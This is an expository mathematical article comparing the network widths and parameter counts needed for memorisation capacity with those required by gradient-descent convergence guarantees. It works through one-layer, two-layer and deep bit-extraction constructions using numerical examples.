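# Why memorisation capacity and optimisation guarantees for neural networks give different widths

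## What do the two questions ask, and what do they count?

Memorisation capacity and optimisation guarantees both concern how large a neural network must be to fit N training examples exactly. A memorisation result shows that suitable weights exist, while an optimisation guarantee shows that a training algorithm, usually gradient descent from a random start, reaches such weights. About √N units per layer can be enough for a fit to exist, but optimisation guarantees have required widths from N up to N⁸. Comparing these numbers requires knowing which data each theorem covers and how it defines size.

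### The network and its training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, built from units, or neurons. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write a unit as σ(w·x + b). The unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation). The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

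In a fully connected network the units stand in layers, and each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the layer before. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of m units and a single output, the whole function is

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x + b_m) + c.

A deeper network feeds the first layer's outputs into a second layer of the same kind, and so on. The width m is the number of units in a hidden layer. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so the function above has depth two. (Petersen and Zech count hidden layers only and would give it depth one, a difference worth checking before comparing theorems.)

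The training data are N inputs x₁, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers, with labels y₁, …, y_N. Write θ for all the weights and biases together. The squared loss

loss(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

is zero exactly when the network outputs the right label on every training example. That is interpolation. Gradient descent tries to get there by repeated small steps downhill,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇loss(θₜ),

where the gradient ∇loss collects the slopes of the loss in each weight and η is the step size. The starting point θ₀ is random, typically with independent Gaussian weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs a unit receives. The randomness has a purpose: two units in the same layer that began with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other for ever.

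The loss is not a convex function of θ, because the weights pass through the activation and multiply one another across layers. If it were convex, shaped like a bowl, gradient descent with a small enough step would find the bottom. Petersen and Zech note that without convexity, gradient descent is generally not guaranteed to reach a global minimum; it may stop at a local minimum or a saddle point.

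### The two questions, with their quantifiers

*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits the training error that remains at the end of a run into two parts. The expressive error is the lowest loss that any choice of weights can achieve. The optimisation error is the difference between that loss and the loss the algorithm reached. Memorisation theory deals with the first and convergence theory with the second.

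For the memorisation question, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, ask whether, for every set of N distinct inputs and every choice of labels between −1 and 1, there are weights θ such that f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every i. The memorisation capacity of a network with one output is the largest N for which the answer is yes. The weights are chosen after the inputs and labels, so they may depend on all of them. The theorem concerns whether such weights exist, not how to find them, so a proof may build them by hand, one data point at a time.

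An optimisation guarantee fixes the algorithm, the step size and the distribution of the starting weights θ₀, which are drawn independently of the labels. Typically, the guarantee is that, for the given data, loss(θₜ) tends to zero as t grows, with high probability over θ₀. "With high probability" means that the chance of failure shrinks to zero as the network and the dataset grow. Some theorems apply to any dataset that meets a stated condition, for example that no two inputs lie too close together. Others assume that the data are random as well, so the probability is over both the data and θ₀.

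Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, prove one statement of each kind for the same networks. The first is that, with high probability over the random inputs, for any N real labels and any ε > 0, some θ brings the outputs within ε of the labels. The second is that gradient descent from a specially scaled random start shrinks the loss by at least a constant factor at each step, with high probability over both the inputs and the starting weights.

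### Why a guarantee implies a fit

Suppose a theorem shows that gradient descent drives the loss to zero with probability 0.99 over the starting weights. Because this probability is positive, at least one starting point works, and along that run the outputs come arbitrarily close to the labels. This does not quite prove that an exact fit exists, because a loss can tend to zero without any weights attaining zero. For example, if we train a model with a single weight θ and output e^(−θ) towards the label 0, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, but no finite θ gives exactly 0.

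Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) close this gap in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*. Their theorem uses the Jacobian, the N-by-P matrix of derivatives of the N training outputs with respect to the P parameters. They assume that within a certain distance of θ₀ the Jacobian varies little and its singular values stay between two positive numbers α and β. Then, with a small enough step size, the loss falls geometrically and the weights travel a total distance of at most 4‖f(θ₀) − y‖/α, where ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ is the initial error on the training set. Because this distance is finite, the weights converge to a limit, and because the outputs depend continuously on the weights, that limit fits every example exactly. Bombari and colleagues build their convergence theorem on this result, so the same conclusion holds for it.

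An optimisation guarantee implies that a fit exists, but only for the data it covers. A theorem about random inputs can exclude a small fraction of datasets, such as one in which two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels. Memorisation capacity allows no exceptions, so such a theorem gives no lower bound on it.

The converse is false, because gradient descent can fail to fit the data even when the network has weights that fit it perfectly. Suppose a ReLU network's random initialisation gives every unit in the last hidden layer a negative weighted sum on every training input. These units all output zero, and small changes to earlier weights don't affect the network's output because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Changing the outgoing weights has no effect either, because they only multiply zeros. Gradient descent can therefore change only the output bias, which settles at the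 average of the labels. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls this a dead network and bounds its probability at random initialisation.

Dead starts are more a logical counterexample than a practical problem. With symmetric random weights and zero biases, a unit in the first hidden layer has at most a 50% chance of being off on all the examples, so for 100 independent units the chance that all are off is below 10⁻³⁰. According to Zhang and colleagues, the more serious obstacle is that a narrow network's weights may move far from their initial values and converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is still high.

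### Width, units and parameters

Yun and colleagues remark that the "size" of a network is a vague notion, and they choose the number of hidden units. Others count parameters, and even that has variants: Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, count only the weights that are not zero. For a network whose hidden layers all have width m, the general formula in Siegel (2023), *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, reduces to

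P = dm + (L − 2)m² + Lm + 1.

The first term is the number of weights between the input and the first hidden layer, the second is the number between neighbouring hidden layers, and the remaining terms are for biases and output weights. Widths and parameter counts differ so much because of the m² factor. For example, two adjacent layers of width √N already have N weights between them.

A running example makes this concrete. Take N = 10,000 training examples with d = 1,000 numbers each and a single output, so that √N = 100. Compare one hidden layer of width N, which is enough to fit any such dataset, with two hidden layers of width 2√N, which Yun and colleagues prove is also enough. By their formulas the first network has (d + 2)N parameters and the second 4N + (2d + 6)√N + 1. (The first formula leaves out the single output bias.)

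| Hidden layers | Width | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | N = 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,020,000 |
| Two | 2√N = 200 | 400 | 240,601 |

The second network is 50 times narrower, with 25 times fewer units and about 42 times fewer parameters. It is still over-parameterised, with roughly 24 parameters for each example. Of its 240,601 parameters, 200,000 are weights connecting the thousand inputs to the first hidden layer. So a network that is "small" in this sense has few units but can still have more parameters than examples.

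Counting parameters also shows how large a width of N is for a network with a single hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a network has at least Nd parameters, far more than the number of examples, and that a width of only about N/d gives as many parameters as examples. In the running example, that width is ten units, which gives 10,020 parameters. This count does not establish whether ten units could fit the data, but it does show that a convergence theorem requiring width N in this setting requires about a thousand times as many parameters as examples.

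### Orders of growth and hidden logarithms

Theorems in this field usually give rates of growth rather than exact sizes. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) defines the notation for these rates in the standard way. A = O(B) means that A ≤ cB for some positive constant c, A = Ω(B) means that A ≥ cB for some positive constant c, and A = Θ(B) means both. A = o(B) means that A/B tends to zero as N grows. The widths 2√N and 50√N are therefore both Θ(√N).

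Two uses of Ω are easy to confuse. "Width Ω(√N) is necessary" means every network narrower than some constant times √N fails on some dataset. "Width Ω(√N) suffices" means the fit exists once the width exceeds some constant times √N. The two constants may differ.

The tilde in Õ or Ω̃ means that the notation omits powers of log N as well as constants. Any power of N eventually outgrows any power of log N, but at realistic sizes the omitted factor can be large. Bombari and colleagues describe their requirement as Ω̃(N) parameters between the last two hidden layers, and the precise condition is that the product of those two widths grows faster than N log⁸N. For N = 10,000, the natural logarithm is about 9.2 and its eighth power is about 52 million, more than 5,000 times N. The theorem describes growth and does not prescribe a width for 10,000 examples, but reading Ω̃(N) as "roughly N" would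 give a very wrong idea of what has been proved at that size.

### Every set of inputs, or some set

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is an older measure related to memorisation capacity. A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For the VC dimension to be at least N, the class needs to shatter only one set of N points, whereas memorisation capacity requires success on every set of N distinct inputs.

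Straight lines in the plane show the difference. A line can separate the corners of a triangle under all eight binary labellings, so lines shatter that set of three points. But if three points lie on a common line and the middle one has the opposite label to the other two, no line separates them. Lines therefore shatter every set of two points, but only some sets of three.

A network that can shatter every set of N points can also shatter at least one, so memorisation capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, and any upper bound on the VC dimension also applies to memorisation capacity. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most of order P², so Vardi and colleagues conclude that fitting N points takes Ω(√N) parameters. Yang and Yang call this lower bound relatively weak because it uses only the existence of a single shattered set. Siegel cites a 1997 theorem of Sontag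 showing that a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to shatter every set of N distinct points, even though a well-chosen single set may need only about √N. Any memorisation result with fewer than order N parameters must therefore exclude some datasets, usually those with inputs very close together.

### Necessary sizes and sufficient sizes

Because memorisation requires a network to fit every dataset of N points, a single dataset that no weights fit proves that the network is too small. For one hidden layer of m ReLU units, the proof can use N inputs on a line, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. Each unit adds at most one bend along that line, so the output is piecewise linear with at most m bends. Fitting the labels takes at least N − 2 bends, because the output must alternately rise and fall from one point to the next. If m < N − 2, no weights fit this dataset. N units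 always suffice, so the minimum width for one hidden layer is known to within two units. Yun and colleagues use a similar count of segments to prove that the required width for two hidden layers is Θ(√N).

Convergence theorems usually have no such counterpart. Their hypotheses, like the conditions on the Jacobian in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, are sufficient for gradient descent to succeed, but the theorems don't establish what happens when the hypotheses fail. The proofs assume a certain width in order to verify these hypotheses. Showing that a width is necessary for gradient descent would require following the algorithm on a narrower network and proving that it fails with appreciable probability for the given initialisation and step size. This is far harder than proving that no fit exists. The widths of order N⁴ or N⁶ in the convergence proofs that Yun and colleagues mention are therefore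 what those proofs needed, and a better proof can lower the exponents without any change to the network or the algorithm.

Gradient descent cannot find weights that do not exist, so the minimum width for memorisation is also a lower bound on the width that gradient descent needs to fit the data. For a single hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues put this minimum at about N/d. They put the width in the usual convergence proofs at some polynomial in N, and call the gap huge.

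## How does a network of width about √N fit any N points?

One hidden layer needs about N ReLU units to fit any N distinct inputs. Two hidden layers need only about √N units each, because a unit can then help fit many points. Both constructions begin by projecting the inputs onto a line.

### One unit per point

The one-layer construction is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), a paper mostly about experiments in which networks fit random labels. We pick a direction u and replace each input x with the single number t = u·x. For any two distinct inputs, the directions that give them the same t form a hyperplane. A finite number of hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so a random u gives all N inputs different values of t with probability one. We can then number the points so that t₁ < t₂ < … < t_N.

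All N units use the same direction u and differ only in their biases. Unit j computes max(0, t − b_j), with the b_j interleaved with the data so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < b_N < t_N. Unit j is zero on the first j − 1 points and positive on the rest. The feature matrix, which lists the hidden layer's outputs on the training inputs, therefore has zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it. This makes it invertible, so for any labels there are outgoing weights that produce them.

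Take the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) with labels 1, 0, 1, 0. The direction u = (1, 2) sends them to 1, 2, 3 and 4. (The first coordinate alone would not do, since two of the inputs share it.) With offsets 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the outgoing weights must satisfy

0.5v₁ = 1
1.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = 0
2.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 1
3.5v₁ + 2.5v₂ + 1.5v₃ + 0.5v₄ = 0.

Solving the equations from the top down gives v = (2, −6, 10, −14). Each new unit corrects the output at the next point and leaves the outputs at earlier points unchanged. The weights grow only because of where the bends lie. Offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 also work and give v = (1, −2, 2, −2).

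This network is defined by only 2N + d different numbers, which are the d entries of the direction u, N offsets and N outgoing weights. In the running example of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 numbers each, that is 21,000. The same network written as a fully connected layer has about ten million parameters because every unit has its own copy of u.

Adding depth does not by itself reduce the number of units. The same paper shows how to spread the construction over k layers by cutting the line into intervals and fitting the points of one interval in each layer. The width falls to order N/k, but the total number of units stays at order N because each point still has its own unit.

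### Two hidden layers

Yun and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden ReLU layers of widths m₁ and m₂ can fit any N distinct inputs with labels between −1 and 1 if m₁m₂ ≥ 4N and both widths are multiples of four. Equal widths of 2√N satisfy the inequality.

The proof uses a different activation, the hard-tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to −1 or +1. Two ReLUs make one hard-tanh, since hardtanh(t) = max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) − 1. So fitting the data with hard-tanh layers whose widths satisfy m₁m₂ = N is enough, because doubling both widths gives an equivalent ReLU network.

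The construction projects the inputs onto a line as before, sorts them, and divides them into m₁ consecutive groups of m₂ points. Each unit in the first hidden layer belongs to one group. Its weight and bias map the interval around that group onto the range from −1 to 1, and the hard-tanh clips every point outside the group to −1 or 1. Outputs rise across the group for odd-numbered units and fall for even-numbered ones.

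Suppose N = 16, both layers have four hard-tanh units, and the projected values are 1, 2, …, 16. The first unit in the first layer outputs −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 on points 1 to 4, and +1 on all later points. The second outputs +1 on points 1 to 4, then 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 on points 5 to 8, and −1 on all later points. The third unit's output rises across points 9 to 12, and the fourth's falls across points 13 to 16.

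The four outputs sum to 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 on points 1 to 4, then to the same values in reverse order on points 5 to 8, and this pattern repeats on points 9 to 16. The alternation folds the line into a zigzag, so each of the four values occurs exactly once in every group.

Each unit in the second hidden layer is assigned one height and must output the correct labels for the four points there. The third unit, for example, is assigned height 1.25, where points 3, 6, 11 and 14 lie. Its four incoming weights and bias are five numbers that must satisfy only four equations, which leaves one degree of freedom. Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) with bias −1.25 give exactly zero at these four points, so adding any multiple of them to a solution leaves the unit's input there unchanged. At every other point, this addition moves the input up or down, and a large enough multiple moves it past ±1, where the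 hard-tanh clips it.

If the labels of points 3, 6, 11 and 14 are 0.5, −0.25, 1 and 0.25, the solutions are the weights (w, w + 1, w + 2, w + 3) with bias −1.5 − 1.25w, for any w. Taking w = 3, which gives weights (3, 4, 5, 6) and bias −5.25, is enough to make the clipped output −1 or +1 at all twelve remaining points. For example, the unit's input before clipping is −1 at point 2, 2 at point 4, 1.75 at point 5 and −2.25 at point 7.

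The clipped values still have to cancel. For this, the construction adds a positive multiple in odd-numbered units, so that points above the unit's height go to +1 and points below it to −1, and a negative multiple in even-numbered units, which reverses the two. The result for N = 16 is:

| Second-layer unit | Height | Gives the label of points | Gives +1 on points | Gives −1 on points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
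| 1 | 0.25 | 1, 8, 9, 16 | 2–7, 10–15 | none |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2, 7, 10, 15 | 1, 8, 9, 16 | 3–6, 11–14 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | 4, 5, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 7–10, 15, 16 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 4, 5, 12, 13 | 1–3, 6–11, 14–16 | none |

At point 6 the four units output +1, −1, the label y₆ and +1, which add up to y₆ + 1. At every point, the three clipped outputs sum to +1, so the four units sum to the label plus 1. The output layer adds the four outputs with weight 1 and subtracts 1, so the network returns the correct label on all sixteen points.

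Real data are not evenly spaced, so a plain sum of the first-layer outputs no longer puts the chosen points at the same height. Yun and colleagues prove that, for any spacing, some combination with strictly positive weights does, and the rest of the argument still holds.

The example has two hidden layers of 8 ReLU units each, or 16 in total. At N = 16, the one-layer construction also needs 16 units. For larger N, the two-layer construction needs fewer, because its total of 4√N grows much more slowly than N.

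The theorem does not limit the size of the weights, which become large when inputs lie close together. If two neighbouring inputs are a thousandth of their group's interval apart, the first layer's outputs for them differ by only 0.002. The second layer may need a weight of about 1,000 to turn this into a difference of 2.

### Where the labels go

In this theorem, the width is about √N, but the number of parameters is still at least of order N. In the construction, the first hidden layer depends on the inputs but not on the labels, and the output weights are all 1, so relabelling the data would require changing only the incoming weights and biases of the second hidden layer. With hard-tanh units, there are m₂(m₁ + 1) = N + m₂ of these parameters, barely more than one per label. For 10,000 points and two hidden layers of 100 units, there are 10,100.

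Converting to ReLUs doubles both widths, which gives 40,000 weights between the two hidden layers. In this construction, the 200,000 input weights in the running example form 200 vectors, each a multiple of a single direction u. Yun and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the common view that memorising N points takes at least N connections. The gain over one hidden layer comes from the connections between the two layers, nearly all of which the construction uses to store labels.

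A network can also be narrower than √N if it is deeper. Yun and colleagues split the sorted points into subsets and fit each subset with its own pair of adjacent layers. A few extra units per layer carry the projected input forward and collect the results. The network can fit all N points if these pairs together have on the order of N connections. For a fixed input dimension, memorisation capacity therefore grows at least in proportion to the parameter count, and Sontag's theorem shows that it cannot grow faster. Deep networks can fit N points with fewer than N parameters if the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, but Yang and Yang prove that on the order of N parameters are again needed if that distance may be exponentially small.

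### Class labels

With several outputs, the second hidden layer needs a separate block of units for each output, but all the blocks can share the first hidden layer. The condition for C outputs becomes m₁m₂ ≥ 4NC. Classification can therefore require very wide layers, because the usual target is a list of C numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand classes, two hidden layers of equal width would each need about 63,000 units.

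A third hidden layer removes the factor C. Yun and colleagues assign each class its own number between −1 and 1 and use the two-layer construction to output that number for every image. The extra layer then contains one gate per class, made of four ReLUs, whose output is 1 at the number for that class and falls to 0 before the number for any other. The construction works if m₁m₂ ≥ 4N and the third hidden layer has 4C units. For ImageNet, with inconsistently labelled images removed, the widths are 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Yun and colleagues note that this network is smaller than those used in practice, but that the comparison disregards optimisation. One reason for that caveat is the large weights in the gates. Even when evenly spaced, a thousand numbers between −1 and 1 are only about 0.002 apart, so each gate needs an incoming weight of about 500 to separate its class from the next.

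### Why two layers need about √N units each

Counting straight pieces gives a lower bound on the width that matches the construction up to a constant factor. The dataset is the same as for one hidden layer, with N inputs equally spaced along a line and alternating labels. Fitting it takes at least N − 1 pieces.

The count uses two rules. A sum of two functions with k and l pieces has at most k + l − 1 pieces, because the bends add up. Applying a ReLU to a function with k pieces gives at most 2k, because each piece can cross zero only once. With m₁ units in the first hidden layer, the input to any unit in the second has at most m₁ + 1 pieces and that unit's output at most 2m₁ + 2. Adding m₂ such outputs gives at most

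2m₁m₂ + m₂ + 1

pieces. If 2m₁m₂ + m₂ + 2 < N, no choice of weights fits this dataset. Every unit in the second layer can bend on each piece it receives, so the widths multiply, whereas units in the same layer only add bends. The zigzag in the construction exploits the same multiplication.

For 10,000 points and layers of equal width, 70 units per layer are too few, since the formula gives 9,872, which is below 10,000. The construction works with 200 units per layer, so the smallest width that fits every dataset of this size is from 71 to 200. For large N, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 2√2.

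### Data in general position

Points on a line are the worst case for a single hidden layer because every unit is a function of one variable along the line, so the network gains nothing from having d input coordinates. Typical data do not lie on a line, and a much smaller layer can be enough for them. The usual assumption is general position, meaning that no d + 1 inputs lie on a common hyperplane.

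Baum worked out this case for threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988), he proved that one hidden layer of N/d such units, rounded up, can produce any division of N points in general position into two classes. Some divisions require that many units. Earlier results had used N − 1 units for arbitrary points.

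One unit can handle d points at once, because in d dimensions there is a hyperplane through any d points, and if the points are in general position it misses all the others. Yun and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks using the gates described above. They take d points from the same class, place a gate on the hyperplane through them, and scale its incoming weights until every other point falls outside the gate. The gate then outputs 1 on its d points and 0 on the rest, and its outgoing weight adds 1 to the score for that class. Each gate uses four ReLUs, so 4N/d + 4C units are enough for N points in C classes. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each in ten classes, 106 ReLUs are enough instead of 50,000.

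General position is easy to satisfy, because adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs produces it with probability one. But it doesn't guarantee any minimum distance, so a hyperplane through 3,072 images may pass extremely close to another image. The closer it passes, the larger the gate's weights have to be.

*Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2024) finds the width needed to fit arbitrary real labels to within a factor of about two. With a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an even number m of hidden units is enough for almost every set of inputs if md ≥ 2N. If m(d + 2) < N, the network has fewer parameters than labels, and every set of inputs has some labelling that the network cannot fit. In the running example, nine units are too few and twenty are enough. For ReLUs, the paper cites a bound by Bubeck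 and colleagues of 4⌈N/d⌉ units, which is forty in the example.

Forty is well below the 200 per layer that the construction with two hidden layers needs for arbitrary inputs. One hidden layer can therefore be narrower than √N when the inputs are in general position and d is much larger than √N. A second hidden layer reduces the required width when d is small compared with √N, or when the theorem has to cover points on a line.

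Baum had already suggested that two hidden layers with about √N threshold units in total might be enough, given suitable restrictions on the inputs. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, explains why threshold units need such restrictions. A first layer of m threshold units cuts a line into at most m + 1 intervals, and all points in the same interval produce identical outputs, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Some datasets on a line therefore require about N units in the first layer. A ReLU or hard-tanh unit passes on how far along the interval a point lies, which the two-layer construction needs. Vershynin's theorem largely confirms Baum's suggestion for threshold networks. It assumes inputs of length one that are sufficiently far apart, and it requires more connections than points by a factor of order log⁵N.

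### Huang's earlier construction

Guang-Bin Huang reached the √N rate for sigmoid units in 2003 by choosing the first layer at random. The construction starts from a fact about one hidden layer, which *Extreme learning machine* (Huang, Zhu and Siew, 2006) states for infinitely differentiable activations. If N hidden units have random weights and biases, their feature matrix on N distinct inputs is invertible with probability one, so solving a linear system for the outgoing weights fits any labels. The activation must not be a polynomial. With σ(t) = t, for instance, the matrix has rank at most d + 1. The sigmoid meets the requirements, but the result fails for ReLUs because every unit can be off on two of the inputs, in which case the matrix has two rows of zeros and is not invertible.

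To get below N units, Huang divided the points into K groups of N/K. A random layer of N/K units has an invertible feature matrix on each group, and all K groups can share these units because the random weights do not depend on the group. Each of K units in the second hidden layer then fits the labels of one group. Its output on the other groups would be wrong, so Huang added 2K units to the first layer to filter out those groups. The two layers have widths N/K + 2K and K. Their total, N/K + 3K, is smallest when K = √(N/3), where it equals 2√(3N).

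For 10,000 points and K = 50, the layers have 300 and 50 units, or 350 in total. The later construction uses 400 ReLUs or 200 hard-tanh units. *Simplification of a specific two-hidden-layer feedforward networks* (Chen, Huang and Siew, 2003) merges each pair of filter units into one unit with a specially designed activation. For a single output, this reduces the smallest total to 2√(2N), or about 283 units for 10,000 points.

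Huang's network approximates the labels to any desired accuracy, while the hard-tanh construction fits them exactly. A sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so it can make an unwanted contribution arbitrarily small but cannot remove it. Yun and colleagues position every first-layer unit according to the data, whereas Huang draws most of the first layer's weights at random, as at the start of training, and never adjusts them.

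## Can depth reduce the number of parameters below N?

Depth can reduce the number of parameters below N if the inputs are separated by a minimum distance and the labels come from a finite list. Vardi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, about √N parameters are enough in a network with about √N layers and at most 12 units per layer. The construction with two hidden layers uses roughly one weight per label, whereas the deep construction stores many labels in the digits of a single weight and uses its layers to read them out.

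Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir used this technique, bit extraction, in 1998 to prove that deep networks have a large VC dimension, before it was applied to memorisation. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) describes how the network selects one of several stored binary numbers and then extracts a particular bit. In a VC-dimension proof, one can choose inputs that encode which number and which bit to read, which is not possible in a memorisation proof. Park, Lee and colleagues first reduced the number of parameters below N, to about N^(2/3), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020). Vardi and colleagues reached √N by storing the positions of the inputs in the weights along with the labels.

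### Packing a block of data into two numbers

The first unit projects the inputs onto a line, as in the shallower constructions, but now the spacing matters. For N inputs at least δ apart, some direction keeps every two projections at least about δ/(N²√d) apart. The network then stretches the line until all gaps are at least 2. If no input is longer than r, the points end up between 0 and

R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ.

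Each point now has its own integer part, which takes about log₂R binary digits to write down.

The construction sorts the points and cuts them into blocks of neighbours. For each block, it joins the integer parts of the points end to end to make one binary number, u, and joins the labels to make another, w. Suppose a block has three points at 1.6, 4.3 and 6.8, with labels 2, 3 and 1. In three binary digits, the integer parts 1, 4 and 6 are 001, 100 and 110, so u is 001100110, or 102 in decimal. In two binary digits, the labels are 10, 11 and 01, so w is 101101, or 45 in decimal.

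The next layers find the block an input belongs to. They check the blocks one at a time, using a gate for each block that outputs 1 on its points and 0 on all others. The gate's outgoing weights are the block's u and w, so only the pair for the input's block reaches later layers. This takes about three layers per block, with only a few units in each layer.

The remaining layers receive the projected point x together with u and w, and go through the stored points one at a time. For x = 4.3, they first read the position 1 and the label 2. A gate g tests whether x lies between 1 and 2. It does not, so g = 0 and the unit max(0, 8g − 8 + label) outputs 0. The second position is 4 and the second label is 3. Since x lies between 4 and 5, g = 1 and the unit outputs 3. The third position is 6, and x does not lie between 6 and 7, so the unit outputs 0. The network adds the three outputs and returns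 3, the correct label.

The saving comes from sharing these reading layers across all blocks. With k blocks of N/k points, the number of layers needed to find the block is proportional to k, and the number needed to read it is proportional to N/k times the digits per point. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of layers is smallest when k is about √N, which makes that total about √N too. Every layer after the first has a bounded number of parameters, so the network also has about √N parameters.

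### How ReLUs read a binary digit

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 where a digit changes. Vardi and colleagues get round this with a triangle function due to Matus Telgarsky,

φ(z) = max(0, max(0, 2z) − max(0, 4z − 2)),

which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as z goes from ½ to 1. Applying φ to its own output i times gives a zigzag with 2^(i−1) teeth. The i-th binary digit of z is 1 where the zigzag slopes down and 0 where it slopes up.

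To detect the slope, the network tracks two copies of z that start slightly apart. For w = 45, which has six binary digits, z is 45/64, or 180/256, and the copies start at 181/256 and 182/256. Their values, in units of 1/256, change as follows.

| Applications of φ | First copy | Second copy | First minus second | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181 | 182 | | |
| 1 | 150 | 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 212 | 216 | −4 | 0 |
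| 3 | 88 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 176 | 160 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 160 | 192 | −32 | 0 |
| 6 | 192 | 128 | 64 | 1 |

The digits are 101101, as expected. The size of the difference doubles at each step, so it is known in advance. A ReLU can therefore turn negative differences into 0 and scale positive ones to exactly 1.

*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes a variant that reads the first binary digit of a number t, replaces t with 2t minus that digit, and repeats. In both versions, each further digit requires a fixed number of units. A single hidden layer would need about one unit for each bend in the zigzag, and the number of bends doubles with every digit.

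### Trading width for depth

Vardi and colleagues also treat networks of limited depth. They split the data into N/L² subsets of L² points, fit each subset with its own narrow network of depth about L, and place these networks side by side. The combined network has about N/L parameters, up to logarithms. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and depth L is at most of order PL log P, so no network of that depth can use far fewer parameters. At constant depth, the same bound requires at least order N/log N parameters. Reducing the number of parameters substantially below N therefore requires a depth that grows with N.

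Yang and Yang describe the full range between narrow and wide networks. For a fixed input dimension and inputs of length at most one, they construct ReLU networks that fit any N δ-separated points with C possible labels, where

m²L² log m = O(N(log(1/δ) + log C)).

The factor log m appears because a layer of width m can extract about log m digits at once. The table gives the resulting sizes, without constant factors, when 1/δ and C are at most powers of N.

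| Shape | Width | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant depth | √N | constant | N |
| Equal width and depth | N^(1/4) | N^(1/4) | N^(3/4) |
| Constant width | constant | √(N log N) | √(N log N) |

The constant-depth row comes from a separate result that does not use bit extraction. A ReLU network of width m and depth L can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable with about m²L pieces. N pieces are enough to pass through N points, whatever their labels or spacing, so at constant depth a width of about √N suffices.

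Yang and Yang also prove two lower bounds for networks that fit every such dataset:

m²L = Ω(min{N, log(1/δ) + √(N log C)})

m²L² = Ω(max{N log C/(log N + log C), min{N, log²(1/δ)}}).

The first is in effect a bound on the parameter count, since m²L is about P when d is fixed. The proofs compare the number of datasets the network must fit with the number of different output patterns its parameters can produce. Even for one fixed set of N inputs, there are C^N ways to assign the labels.

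If 1/δ, C and the width m all grow like powers of N, then log m is of order log N and cancels the logarithms on the right of the upper bound, which becomes m²L² = O(N). The second lower bound is also of order N, so this trade-off between width and depth is optimal up to a constant. With only two labels, the lower bound falls to N/log N, which leaves a gap of a factor of log N between the two bounds.

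At constant width, log m no longer grows, so the depth in the table is √(N log N) instead of √N. Vardi and colleagues prove that the extra logarithm is unavoidable if C grows like a power of N, because specifying N labels then takes about N log N bits, and networks with P parameters can produce at most order P² arbitrary bits.

### The precision of the weights

A weight needs many bits to store several labels. If each of P parameters has B bits, a network of a given shape has at most 2^(PB) different settings. N points have 2^N binary labellings, so fitting all of them requires PB to be at least N. With √N parameters, each therefore needs at least √N bits. Vardi and colleagues show that, for any B up to √N, about N/B parameters with about B bits each are enough, which matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Using more than √N bits per weight does not reduce the number of parameters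 further, because the VC bound of order P² holds at any precision.

At a fixed precision, the number of parameters must therefore again grow in proportion to N. With 32-bit weights, it must be at least N/32. Experiments discussed later measure how much of the weights' storage capacity trained networks use.

In the running example, the construction needs much more precision than standard floating-point numbers provide. If the 10,000 inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least 0.01 apart, then R is about 5.6 trillion and each position takes 43 binary digits. Each of the 625 blocks contains 16 points, so u has 16 × 43 = 688 binary digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so rounding u to that format would keep the first position in the block and lose almost everything after it.

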